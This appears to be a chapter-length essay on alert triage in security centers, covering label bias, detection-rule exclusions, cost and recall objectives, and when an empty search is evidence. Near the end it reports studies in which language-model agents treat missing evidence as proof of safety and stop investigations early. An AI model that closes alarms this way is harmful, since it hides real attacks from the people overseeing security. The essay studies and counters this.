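*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a study of an AI companion in a university's security center, shows how much that verdict can leave out. The researchers compared the companion's draft verdict with the analyst's final one on 108 tickets. On seven, the draft verdict was malicious, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of these was a clear error by the companion. The alarm's documentation linked to a known piece of malware as an example, and the companion described that malware as if it were on the computer in question.

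The other six were judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched the signature of a known attack tool. The companion classed the traffic as malicious, and the analysts reasonably closed the tickets because nothing had got through. But the analysts' verdicts are misleading as training labels, because a model that learns from them that the traffic is harmless may close the same alarm when the firewall lets the traffic in.

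Doubt also tends to be left out of the record. The companion rated 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. In 15 of those 26, the alarm concerned a service that students at the university often use to connect a private computer to the internet. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no tool that could have provided this information, so these tickets show why dispositions are worth learning from. But on 26 of the full set of 108 tickets, analysts deleted the companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. A model trained on those reports would learn from firm verdicts where the drafts had expressed doubt.

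A person closed every ticket, but the labels are still not independent of the software. Analysts read the companion's draft before deciding, and on 35 tickets they filed its text word for word. If the center trained a new companion on the filed reports, it would partly be training on the old companion's output.

The study covers six analysts at one university who chose which tickets to give the companion, and nobody checked afterward which tickets involved real attacks. It therefore can't show how often a "benign" label is wrong. Canale's reward-training experiment avoided this problem only because Canale had planted the attacks, which a real security center can't do with its past alarms.

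### Three systems and their labels

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) trained AACT, a system at the security company Sophos, directly on analysts' dispositions to predict whether an analyst would put an alarm into an investigation. Its most important inputs are how often analysts recently investigated alarms of the same category, measured over one, seven and 30 days. An alarm that analysts leave out of an investigation is immediately labeled "benign". In six months of live use, AACT cut the alarms analysts saw by 61%, with a reported miss rate of 1.36%.

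To counter the feedback problem, Turcotte and colleagues removed AACT's own closures from the training data, which discarded 728,834 of 1,202,868 alarms. They also send analysts a sample of the alarms that AACT would otherwise close, spread across categories so that common types don't crowd out the rest. The sample provides new training labels and the estimate of the miss rate.

Because analysts supply those labels, the 1.36% measures how often AACT closes an alarm that an analyst would have investigated, and doesn't count attacks that both would have dismissed. In nearly every case, another alarm from the same incident still reached an analyst. The two exceptions came to light later, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to analysts' labeling mistakes. They say that customers report most wrong labels, which Sophos then corrects. But Sophos sends customers the investigations it opens, so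 they can presumably spot a false alarm there much more easily than a true alarm that Sophos closed.

If a category of alarm has never occurred at a customer, AACT sets its local investigation rate to zero, the same value it gives to a category that analysts always dismiss. Other inputs can separate the two, such as the time since the category last appeared and its rate across all customers. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a prior estimate would be more principled. In the password example, a prior estimate of 3% would have kept a new type of alarm under human review until reviewers had evidence that it was harmless.

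Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, use analysts' past decisions to revise the written instructions for a language model that triages alarms. After the model gives its verdicts, a second step compares them with those decisions and rewrites the instructions. REFINE accepts only a version that escalates everything the analysts escalated in the training sample. Chen, Long and Wang treat the labels as the organization's own standard rather than as the truth, and they regard disagreements between analysts as legitimate differences in judgment. Perfect recall on this sample therefore means perfect agreement with recorded escalations, and if analysts dismissed a real attack, REFINE scores better by dismissing it too.

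After deployment, people check a sample of the alarms REFINE has closed, and a single missed alarm triggers a rewrite from the most recent records. Chen and colleagues drop older examples because standards change. For example, an internet address that once required escalation may be safe to dismiss after the firewall starts blocking it.

Dropping old records removes a rare type of alarm from the sample if its last true example is older than the chosen period. Chen and colleagues searched each period for as many real threats as they could find, but two of their four training samples still contained only eight and nine threats among 100 alarms. The recent records also date from after deployment, so an owner has to keep unchecked closures from entering them as "dismiss" labels.

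*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) depends much less on verdicts. It is designed to work with few labels by grouping alarms according to the command that started the program responsible. This reduced 102 million alarms to about 16,000 clusters, 1,638 of which accounted for more than half of the alarms. When a new alarm falls into a cluster, Carbon Filter checks whether its other features are unusual for that cluster. If the alarm fits no cluster, its score depends on how common the command is on that device, in that organization and across all customers. Oliver and colleagues report that Carbon Filter filters out 82% of false alarms and misclassifies at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

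Carbon Filter mostly counts how often commands occur, so a wrong "benign" label does it little damage. It assumes that common activity is usually harmless, but that assumption fails if an attacker imitates a common command closely enough. Evaluating it still required experts' verdicts on more than 10,000 alarms. Experts tend to look at alarms that somebody already found suspicious, so any error rate estimated from such verdicts has to account for how people chose the alarms.

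### The Exclusion Ratchet

People can also create one-sided feedback by hand when they write exclusions, which stop a noisy detection rule from alerting in a given circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured what happens to exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Practitioners from many organizations contribute to it, and many commercial and open security products use it.

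One rule in the collection raises an alarm when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus set it off every time because they remove Defender's tasks and add them back. So in December 2022, a maintainer excluded every account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which marks a machine's account, not a person's. This stopped the false alarms, but the rule now also misses an intruder who deletes the tasks through a machine account. The rule includes no date or condition for reconsidering the exception.

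Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared successive versions of 2,355 rules across 8,234 revisions over nine years. They counted an exclusion as added when a rule's exceptions grew and its coverage did not. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The pattern wasn't due to a few noisy rules, since 481 of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed ended up narrower than they began and only 37 ended up wider. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer just added an entry to an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure would not detect.

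Most exclusions also stay in force for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 89.9% are still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. About half of all removals happen within the first six months, so an exclusion still in force after a year will probably stay.

The researchers then tested whether maintainers revisit an exclusion sooner when a mistake would matter more. Each rule lists the attack techniques it is meant to catch, and some techniques have only one rule. Maintainers had removed 8 of 71 exclusions from rules that were the only one for a technique and 175 of 1,268 from the others, and the difference in persistence was well within chance (p = 0.49). With only 71 cases, the test could have missed a modest difference. But if maintainers had removed these exclusions at twice the rate of the others, about 20 of the 71 would have been removed.

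By choosing a suitable filename, an attacker with no special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusion entries that name a file or folder. The study did not look for attackers who had done this.

The counts are reasonably reliable. One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and could not decide 27 of them from the text alone. The researcher confirmed 83% of the detected exclusions that could be judged and estimated that the method finds about 91% of all exclusions. Nobody repeated the check. The method's known errors mostly lead it to underestimate the ratio.

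Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because an exclusion stops the alarm that would have led somebody to reconsider it. This is the same mechanism as in the password example, and it would explain why removals happen early, while somebody still remembers the change. They say this explanation fits the data, but they did not measure it. Exclusions may also last for a more innocent reason, which is that they are correct. A backup program that was harmless in 2022 is usually still harmless in 2025, so a correct exclusion should last, and maintainers would have no reason to revisit it sooner on one rule than on another.

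The study is useful but indirect evidence about learned triage. It shows that exclusions can accumulate for years without machine learning, but not how many attacks were missed, because the researchers did not observe a working security center. The ratio of 5.4 to 1 also does not predict how a model will behave, because retraining can reverse thousands of learned dismissals in one night if the new data contain the right labels. But a reviewer can find and question an exclusion, which is a dated line of text, while a model that has learned to close a type of alarm leaves no such line.

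### Getting the missing labels

The simplest remedy for exclusions is an expiry date, which Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend so that keeping an exclusion requires a decision. A written reminder isn't enough. One rule in the collection detects programs that handle Windows backup copies, as ransomware does before it encrypts files. It excludes everything in the "Program Files" folders, with a comment that users should replace that exclusion with the specific programs they use. The exclusion hasn't changed in three and a half years. With an expiry date, the rule would start raising those alarms again, and somebody could look at a few before renewing or narrowing the exclusion. The date achieves very little if people can renew an exclusion without looking at any alarms.

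A team with thousands of exclusions can begin with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. In SigmaHQ, 657 of the 5,336 entries that name files or folders fit that description. Another 984 were narrow and required special privileges to satisfy, so they can wait.

Expiry works for learned closures too. An owner can let a model close one type of alarm for six months and then send that type back to people for a while. In the password example, three months of full review would bring the estimate back to the break-even point, provided the owner had kept the model's closures out of the data.

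Random escalation provides labels continuously. The system picks some of the alarms it is about to close, sends them to a person and records the probability of picking each one. That probability makes it possible to correct for biased sampling. If people review every alarm the model escalates but only one in ten of those it would close, each reviewed alarm from the second group should count ten times in training and in error rates. AACT's data show why this correction matters. Analysts had investigated 13% of all the alarms, but 34% of those left after Turcotte and colleagues removed the automatic closures. Weighting cannot correct for a type of alarm that had no chance of review.

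A 10% sample produces labels slowly. People would review ten password alarms a quarter, with a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three true ones, rising to 62% over three quarters. When the sample does include a true alarm, that alarm counts as ten, so the estimate jumps from far too low to far too high. Measuring such small rates well takes a much larger sample. It is therefore better to reopen the whole type after finding one true alarm in the sample, much as REFINE rewrites its instructions after a single miss. Reviewers should also not see the model's score or know that an alarm comes from the sample, because either would suggest the answer.

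It may be practical to review every alarm in the rarest categories instead of sampling them. Sophos's data contained 4,002 categories over six months, and 2,246 of them made up 99.8% of the alarms. The other 1,756 shared about 2,400 alarms, or roughly 13 a day across all customers. Some of these categories are only formatting errors, but reviewing all 2,400 alarms would take a fifth of the work of reviewing a 1% sample of the whole stream, and would cover the alarms that such a sample nearly always misses.

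Finally, the ticketing system needs a label for "closed without finding out". Suppose analysts had closed 60 of the first 100 password alarms because they ran out of time or evidence. If the system records those 60 as benign, the estimate is one in 100, or 1%, which starts the decline. If training treats them as unknown, the estimate is one in 40, or 2.5%, and the alarms keep reaching people. Leaving out the unknowns doesn't fully solve the problem, because the alarms that people can't resolve are probably not typical. A senior analyst should investigate some of them fully.

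Attacks that the firewall stopped and alerts that software closed also each need their own label. An analyst in a hurry will still choose "benign" if "closed without finding out" opens another form or counts against them in a review, so both labels have to be equally quick to select, and "closed without finding out" has to carry no penalty.

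## Objectives that protect rare alarms

Better labels improve a system's estimate of whether an alarm is true, but the objective still determines what happens to a doubtful alarm. An owner who wants to protect rare alarms can set a penalty for misses, require a minimum recall, fix the number of reviews, judge the system by its worst results, or write rules that exempt certain alarms from triage. These options differ mainly in what the owner must know in advance. For example, setting a penalty requires an estimate of harm, while setting a minimum recall requires plenty of past true alarms.

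### Putting a price on misses

The most direct option is to charge more for a miss than for a wasted review. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule for decisions with unequal costs. With A as the extra cost of closing a true alarm and B as the extra cost of escalating a false one, it gives the familiar break-even probability:

p* = B / (A + B)

Here the owner chooses the costs instead of inferring them from an existing objective. The rule minimizes expected cost if the costs and probabilities are right.

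Elkan recommends training the model to estimate probabilities from the unaltered data and applying the threshold afterward. The owner can then change the penalty for a miss without retraining. This also keeps the penalty out of the training reward, where an algorithm such as GRPO could cancel it by rescaling. A common alternative is to remove false alarms from the training data so that a standard classifier, which uses a 50% threshold, behaves as if its threshold were lower. For a threshold of 0.1%, that means keeping one false alarm in 999, which discards most of the information about harmless activity.

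The probabilities have to match the queue where the system will work. Suppose a vendor trained a model on data in which half the alarms were true, and the model gives an alarm a 90% probability of being true. In a queue where only 1% of alarms are true, the same evidence implies a probability of about 8%. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, which assumes that true and false alarms each look the same in the training data and the queue, and that only their proportions differ.

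The costs also need to be measured from a common baseline. Elkan gives the example of a well-known bank loan dataset, whose cost table assigns 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. The bank has the same money after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal. The equivalent mistake in triage is to count ten minutes spent on a false alarm but not ten minutes spent on a true one. This hardly matters when a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, but when it is only as bad as five, correcting the mistake raises the break-even probability that an alarm is true from one in six to one in five.

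Weighting errors by their consequences fails on the rarest alarms because the model has no good estimate of p for them. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, a standard method of simplifying decision trees often produces a tree that always predicts the common class, and no threshold can then separate one alarm from another. Smoothing the estimates helps. Laplace smoothing, for example, adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to each type's counts, so a type with no history starts at 50%. With a break-even of 0.1%, the system would start closing that type only after people had reviewed about 1,000 alarms without finding a true one. This is very cautious, but it avoids AACT's practice of giving a new category the same local rate as one that analysts always dismiss.

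### The PhysioNet contest

The contest that supplied Au-Yeung's data and score is a good test of pricing. PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, held it in 2015. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *False alarm reduction in critical care*, describe how they assembled 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. At least two experts reviewed each alarm. The 38 teams trained their systems on 750 alarms, and the organizers scored them on 500 that the teams never saw, using this formula:

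score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5FN)

TP and FP are the true and false alarms the system let through, and FN and TN are the true and false alarms it suppressed. Because the score is a ratio, the break-even point depends on the system's current score, S. One more alarm changes the score roughly in proportion to what it adds to the numerator minus S times what it adds to the denominator.

| | Alarm is true | Alarm is false |
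|---|---|---|
| Let through | 1 − S | −S |
| Suppress | −5S | 1 − S |

If the alarm has probability p of being true, suppressing it scores better when (1 − p)(1 − S) − 5pS is greater than p(1 − S) − (1 − p)S. This simplifies to:

p < 1 / (2 + 4S)

The break-even is 0.28 at a score of 0.4 and 0.19 at 0.8, which is close to the winning scores. Only at a perfect score does it fall to one in six, the figure for a simple five-to-one penalty. The formula therefore allows the most suppression when a system is performing badly.

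A break-even of 19% is very high for these alarms. In the test data, 12 of 102 alarms for a stopped heart (12%) were true, as were 6 of 40 (15%) for ventricular fibrillation or flutter, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A system scoring about 0.8 on everything else would therefore score higher by suppressing all 142 of these alarms without reading the signals than by letting them all through. The leading entries read the signals and scored much higher than either approach would, but whenever the signals were uninformative, suppressing the alarm was the better choice for the score.

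The best entry in the main event, by Plesinger's team, suppressed 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones. In a second event, systems could also use the 30 seconds of data after each alarm. The winning entry, by Fallet's team, suppressed 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. Without the extra data, it suppressed 77% and 6%. With the extra data, Plesinger's entry suppressed 5% of the true alarms, down from 8%.

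More evidence can therefore reduce misses without a change in the penalty for them. Among the nine leading entries, however, the share of true alarms suppressed fell for three, stayed the same for three and rose for three. The comparison is also rough because the second event used only half the test alarms. If that half contained half of the 157 true alarms, the winner's 1% was a single alarm, which is compatible with a real miss rate as high as 6%. Clifford and colleagues call the result debatable but possibly acceptable in clinical use, if a 30-second delay is also acceptable.

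### A recall floor

Instead of pricing a miss, an owner can limit how often misses occur. Neyman-Pearson classification, named after two statisticians, minimizes the share of false alarms that the system escalates, subject to:

miss rate ≤ α

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, consider it more natural to limit the share of true alarms missed than to assign a weight to each kind of error when people can't agree on the weights or find it morally unacceptable to set them, as in the diagnosis of a severe disease. Their method works with any model that scores alarms. The owner scores some known true alarms that were not used in training, then sets the threshold low enough that very few of them fall below it.

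A threshold that misses five of 100 known true alarms meets a 5% limit on that sample, but it could easily miss more than 5% in future, because the sample's miss rate may be low by chance. For 95% confidence that the threshold meets the limit, it may miss at most one of the 100.

The most cautious threshold the sample can supply is the score of the lowest-scoring known true alarm. If that threshold would miss more than a share α of future true alarms, then all n known ones must have come from the higher-scoring remainder, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^n. To keep this probability below δ, the owner needs:

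n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the miss rate | Known true alarms needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Five known true alarms can support a limit no lower than 45%, which is useless for a serious harm. Tong and colleagues had the same problem with a lung cancer dataset that contained 31 cases of the rarer cancer, when a 5% limit required 59. They avoid the minimum by assuming that the measurements follow normal distributions and calculating the threshold from the fitted curves. The guarantee then depends on how well the curves describe unusual cases, and five examples are too few to check this. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) derives the same minimum for each class when a classifier may decline to decide, so allowing the system to abstain doesn't remove the requirement.

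Conformal methods need fewer examples because their guarantee is weaker. They keep the miss rate below α on average over the samples an owner might have drawn, so any one sample can produce a threshold that is too high. The threshold is the k-th lowest score among the n known true alarms, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A 5% limit needs at least 19 known true alarms, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. With fewer, k is zero and the system escalates everything, so a shortage of data leads to more false alarms rather than missing true ones, provided the owner sets the floor for that alarm type alone.

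In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested such a floor on two public models that detect fire and smoke in camera images. At the common confidence threshold of 0.5, one model missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then set each model's threshold using half of the 4,306 test images, measured the results on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Both models' average miss rates met targets of 10%, 5% and 1%.

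With a 5% target, the models raised an alarm on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images, depending on the model and on how it combined its detections. With the strictest target, 1%, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%. Some images of small or distant fires scored zero because the model detected nothing in them, and a threshold can catch those only by raising an alarm on every image.

Training a model to meet a limit on misses can reduce the false positives that the limit causes. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) built such a limit into the training objective of a model that outlines tumors in medical images. On average, this produced 23% to 42% fewer false positives than adding the limit after training, depending on the limit. It is unknown whether alarm triage would gain as much.

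### A guarantee that resembles a recall floor

Some guarantees limit the share of closed alarms that are true, which can allow far more misses than the same percentage limit on the share of true alarms that are closed. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) certified a limit on the first share for ventricular tachycardia alarms, 71% of which were false in their data. Their system retains an alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. With a 5% limit, it suppressed an average of 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones in the standard test set across three training runs. In the worst run, it suppressed 3 of 137 true alarms.

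That is an excellent result, but the 5% limit didn't guarantee it. In separate experiments on the same alarms, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the number of true alarms suppressed from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, because the system suppressed many more alarms overall. The limit guarantees much less when true alarms are rare. At the supercomputing center in Illinois, known successful attacks caused about 0.01% of alarms, so a system that closed every alarm would easily meet a 5% limit.

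Syed and Yasaei also show that certification takes a lot of data. They tried 885 combinations of thresholds, and because each was another chance to pass by luck, each had to meet a stricter standard of proof. When they chose a combination on one set of alarms and certified it on another, only 1 of 15 runs passed at the 5% limit. With 30 candidates, 7 passed. They estimate that certifying every run with all 885 combinations would take about 4,000 labeled alarms.

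*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) limits the share of all attack alarms that a system automatically assigns to the wrong attack technique. It does not limit the error rate among the alarms the system decides automatically. If the system decides 10% of attack alarms, an overall limit of 5% would allow half of those decisions to be wrong. A buyer offered a guarantee should therefore ask what its denominator is. For recall, the denominator is all true alarms, including those the system closed.

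### A fixed number of reviews

A team that can review K alarms a day can instruct the system to fill all K places with the alarms that have the highest expected harm, p × L, where L is the harm from missing that alarm. This objective rewards finding harm and gives no credit for unused places, so it removes the incentive to shorten the list that weakened Ghifiardi and Rachman's cap on false escalations. It requires only K and a ranking, so the probabilities don't have to be accurate as long as the ranking is right.

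Canale used a version of this measure in the simulated company, counting the attacks each method found before it raised more than ten false alarms a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks in total, but they raised 4,640 false alarms a day and found none within the limit. The best method, which combined weak signals about connected people, devices and services, found 71% within the limit.

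Part of the improvement came from giving less weight to rules that fire often. In one version, Canale divided a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day the rule fires. A score of 0.8 falls to 0.73 if the rule fires once a day and to 0.08 if it fires 90 times. This version produced 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 for a simpler way of combining signals that found the same share of attacks. The discount favors rare alarms, but it can bury a rare attack if the rule that detects it also fires often on harmless activity. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

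Reviewing a fixed number of alarms, K, limits the workload but doesn't guarantee any level of recall. On a busy day, the alarm ranked K + 1 may be well worth reading. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, one method's recall within the same limit fell from 62% to 32%. An intruder could exploit this by setting off a few hundred alarms that look more serious than the real one.

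The ranking may also stop working at another organization. Ghifiardi and Rachman applied two models trained at the telecommunications operator to 237,783 alarms from a government health agency. Threats made up 66.4% of the agency's alarms but only 61.4% and 63.0% of the alarms the models ranked highest, so a random selection would have found more threats. The two organizations recorded several of the input features differently, so this result is better evidence about moving a model than about ranking in general. A buyer should still test a vendor's ranking on local alarms before fixing K.

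### Judging a system by its worst results

With every method so far, good results on other alarms can obscure a failure on one type. Sandireddy's models met the pooled 5% target despite missing more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, because they missed less than 1% of those with both fire and smoke. Smoke alone is often the first sign of a fire, so the pooled target gave the least protection where an early warning would help most. Syed and Yasaei found a similar gap for patients whose monitors had no usable pulse signal. Of the alarms suppressed for these patients, 7.5% were true, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present.

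Group robust optimization addresses this by training the model on whichever group it currently handles worst:

minimize the largest average loss of any alarm type

If training succeeds, no known type of alarm has a higher average loss on the training data than the reported maximum. The owner has to define the types and label every alarm with one. This method is also weak when a type has few examples. A large model can memorize five true alarms, which brings its training loss on that type close to zero. Training then mostly reduces the loss on other types, although the model may still miss a sixth alarm of the first type. One wrong label among the five can also dominate training. A type with no examples has no average loss, so it isn't part of the objective.

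A tail-risk objective doesn't require sorting alarms into types. One such objective, conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. It emphasizes missed alarms because a miss causes a far larger loss than a wasted review. *Conformal Risk Training* showed how to keep this measure under a limit, but it did so for losses from operating a large battery, which are much easier to observe than missed alarms.

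In triage, an objective that minimizes tail risk, measured here as the average loss over the worst 1% of alarms, favors escalating everything. Suppose a system handles 10,000 alarms, with a loss of 1 for each wasted review and 1,000 for each miss. The worst 1% consists of 100 alarms. If the system misses nothing, the average loss in that group is 1 whether it wastes 100 reviews or 9,000. Wasted reviews beyond the first 100 don't increase this average, so the objective needs a separate limit on workload. It also counts only the losses in the data, so an undiscovered miss counts as no loss.

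Syed and Yasaei considered certifying each group of patients separately but concluded that the small groups didn't have enough data. They point out that refusing to suppress alarms in such a group would have little downside, although that is a policy decision, not a statistical one.

### Rules that always escalate

A rule applied outside the model can allow the system to close an alarm only if its score is below the threshold and its type isn't on a list of severe types. This protection requires no probability estimates, and the system can't close a listed type no matter how the model is trained. Recall within triage is therefore 100% for the listed types, although people can still misjudge the alarms that reach them.

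Canale's complete pipeline shows how much such rules can limit the damage. It sent rare, severe signals straight to analysts, along with any alarm whose combined risk score was at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the language model's decision, and the other 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, 23 attacks depended on the model's decision, and four of those did not reach analysts.

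The rules' benefit is clearer with a worse model. When Canale substituted the small model after one pass of supervised training, the pipeline lost 15 of the 25, but it still delivered 112 attacks to analysts. Even a model that closed everything it was allowed to close would have left them 102. The rules add less to average recall than these figures might suggest, since the direct route for severe signals added at most 1.9 percentage points. Better detection mattered more; in one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when working from simply combined signals and 67% when working from linked ones.

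A list protects only the dangers that somebody has named. On attack types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, the whole pipeline found 17%. An owner can partly fix this by listing the alarm types the system may close and sending everything else to a person. A new type then goes to a person until people have reviewed enough of its alarms to add it to the list. This still fails when a new kind of attack sets off a familiar rule, because the alarm then looks like a type the system may close.

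Lists can also grow until they bring back the noise. After each incident, people have a good reason to add an alarm type but no good reason to remove one, which is the Exclusion Ratchet in reverse. Each entry therefore needs an owner, a count of the alarms it produces and a review date.

### One queue under each objective

Suppose a security center receives 10,101 alarms in a month. Of these, 10,000 report unusual logins, a common type, and 100 of those are true. The model gives 500 of the login alarms a 19.4% chance of being true, and 97 of them are. It gives the other 9,500 a chance of about 0.03%, and three of them are true. Another 100 alarms report that an unfamiliar program read stored passwords. Two of these are true, but the model can't distinguish them from the rest and gives all 100 a 2% chance. The center knows of only five true password alarms from earlier years.

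The last alarm is a type the center has never seen. It is real but resembles a backup job, so the model gives it a 0.05% probability of being real. For every alarm type, a miss counts as much as 1,000 wasted reviews.

| Objective | Alarms reviewed | True logins missed (of 100) | True password alarms missed (of 2) | New alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,000 reviews per miss | 600 | 3 | 0 | Missed |
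| 90% recall floor for all alarms together | 500 | 3 | 2 | Missed |
| 90% recall floor for each type | 601 | 3 | 0 | Reviewed |
| 700 reviews, highest expected harm first | 700 | 3 | 0 | Reviewed |
| 500 reviews, highest expected harm first | 500 | 3 | 2 | Missed |
| Lowest worst-type miss rate in 700 reviews | 700 | 3 | 0 | Missed |
| Lowest worst-type miss rate in 500 reviews | 500 | 19 | 0.4 on average | Missed |
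| Lowest average loss in the worst 1% | 10,101 | 0 | 0 | Reviewed |
| Pooled 90% floor, plus a rule for password alarms | 600 | 3 | 0 | Missed |

Under the pooled floor, the system reaches 94% recall while closing every password alarm, because logins supply nearly all the true alarms. Separate floors for each type prevent this. Five known cases are too few to confirm that the system meets a 90% floor for password alarms, so it has to escalate all 100 of them. The new type has no known cases, so it has to be escalated too. Escalating both types adds 101 reviews.

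With 700 reviews, the ranking catches the new alarm almost by accident. The suspicious logins and password alarms leave 100 reviews, and the new alarm's rating of 0.05% puts it just ahead of the routine logins. At 0.02%, it would have come last. An objective that rewarded unused reviews would have closed it at either rating.

When reviews are scarce, the worst-type objective misses more true alarms overall. To hold the miss rate to about 19% for both types, it reviews 81 password alarms in place of 81 suspicious logins. It finds about 1.6 more true password alarms than the simple ranking but misses about 16 more true logins. This is worthwhile only if a stolen password store does roughly ten times as much harm as a hijacked login. An owner who believes that can express it more clearly by giving missed password alarms a higher weight in the objective.

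For this queue, separate floors give the best result for the work involved. A center with many known true logins could use either a penalty or a floor for logins, and escalate every alarm of any type that has too few known cases to set a floor. The extra work depends on how many alarms the small types produce but, as in the Sophos data, it can be small even with a very long list of types.

### Guesses, floods and gaming

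Triage decisions often don't require a precise weight for a miss, although the usual objection to setting one is that nobody knows what it should be. In the example, the same 600 alarms go to people if a miss is weighted anywhere from 50 to just under 2,000 wasted reviews. An owner can run the calculation with a low and a high estimate and debate only the alarms that go to people under one but not the other. Owners who decline to set a weight are still guessing, because a closure-time target gives a miss a weight of zero.

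A recall floor also implies a trade-off between missed events and false alarms, though a less visible one. For one of Sandireddy's models, moving from the 5% target to the 1% target caught another 3.9% of the fire and smoke images and raised alarms on another 6.9% of the harmless ones. If one camera image in 10,000 shows a fire, that is about 18,000 extra false alarms for each extra fire image caught. A city might accept that for a camera above a dry forest, where a second sensor could check each alarm, but probably not if a person had to look at every one. Anyone who proposes a recall floor should have to report how many extra false alarms it would raise for each extra event it caught.

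The same figures support the second objection, that floors bring back the flood of alarms. This can happen when the model separates true alarms from false ones poorly or the limit is very strict. But Syed and Yasaei's system removed three quarters of the false alarms while suppressing 1.5% of the true ones, so protecting recall doesn't always prevent a large reduction in false alarms. If a floor requires more reviews than the team can do, it won't be met in practice, because tired people will skim the excess. The owner then has to pay for more reviewers, improve the detection rules or openly accept a lower floor.

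The third objection, that people can game any new measure, is correct. A team can meet a recall floor by testing on easy alarms, or by counting every alarm from one noisy attack as a separate success. In the Illinois data, counting that way would hide the loss of the two quieter attacks. Someone can also merge a weak type into a strong one before calculating the worst-type result, or lower an alarm's severity label so that an always-escalate rule no longer applies.

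Gaming a recall floor is easier to detect than gaming a closure-time target. An analyst can game a closure-time target just by closing tickets, which looks like ordinary work. Gaming a recall floor requires changing the test set, the list of types or the definition of a true alarm, and each of those changes can leave a dated record. The floor protects rare alarms much better if the people held to it can't make those changes themselves, and if its owner measures recall by incident as well as by alarm.

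## Deciding who or what may close an ambiguous alarm

The owner of a triage system has to decide who or what may close an alarm, as well as how the objective rewards closing one. If triage wrongly escalates a false alarm, an analyst can still dismiss it, but a wrong closure usually ends the checks that could have corrected it. This matters most for ambiguous alarms, where the investigation neither confirms harm nor shows that the activity was harmless. These alarms tend to get closed because language models often treat a search that found nothing as proof that nothing happened.

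### When finding nothing is evidence

Suppose 2% of alarms about an unfamiliar program reading stored passwords are true. Triage searches the logs for related activity and finds none. How far this should lower the estimate depends on how often the same search would come back empty during a real theft. Let p be the probability before the search, m the chance of an empty result if the alarm is true, and h the chance if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

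pm / (pm + (1 − p)h)

Assume the search always comes back empty for a false alarm, so h is 1. If it also misses half of real thefts, an empty result lowers the probability of theft only from 2% to about 1%. To bring it below a break-even of 0.1%, the search would have to reveal about 95% of real thefts. If somebody mistyped the computer's name, the search would come back empty either way and the probability would stay at 2%.

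*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea in terms of coverage. A missing record justifies the answer "no" only if the source is complete and covers everything the question asks about. For example, a full index of a conference's papers can show that no title contains a certain phrase. The top 20 search results can't, and neither can a complete index of the main track alone.

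The researchers tested three small models on 5,000 examples, in pairs that differed only in how much the evidence covered. When the right answer was "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Explaining the rule reduced these error rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Also asking Qwen to check its answer cut its rate to 9%, but it then answered "unknown" in 42% of the cases where "no" was justified. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was incomplete. Even with the rule explained, they identified at most 28% of these cases.

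Larger models also stop too early. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents 175 tasks where, as in a correct closure, the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing. Ten combinations of model and agent software stopped before finishing the required investigation in 22% to 63% of cases. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, the range was 30% to 37%.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues removed a record that an agent needed before it could properly act, such as proof that a charge was a duplicate. The three agents they tested still acted about half the time. Warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, although 43 tasks per agent may have been too few to detect a modest one.

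A failed search can look the same as one that found nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes that tools usually fail without reporting an error and that agents treat an empty reply as data. A search tool can report an outage, but it can't detect that it has overlooked a relevant record.

### Five agents that closed too many alarms

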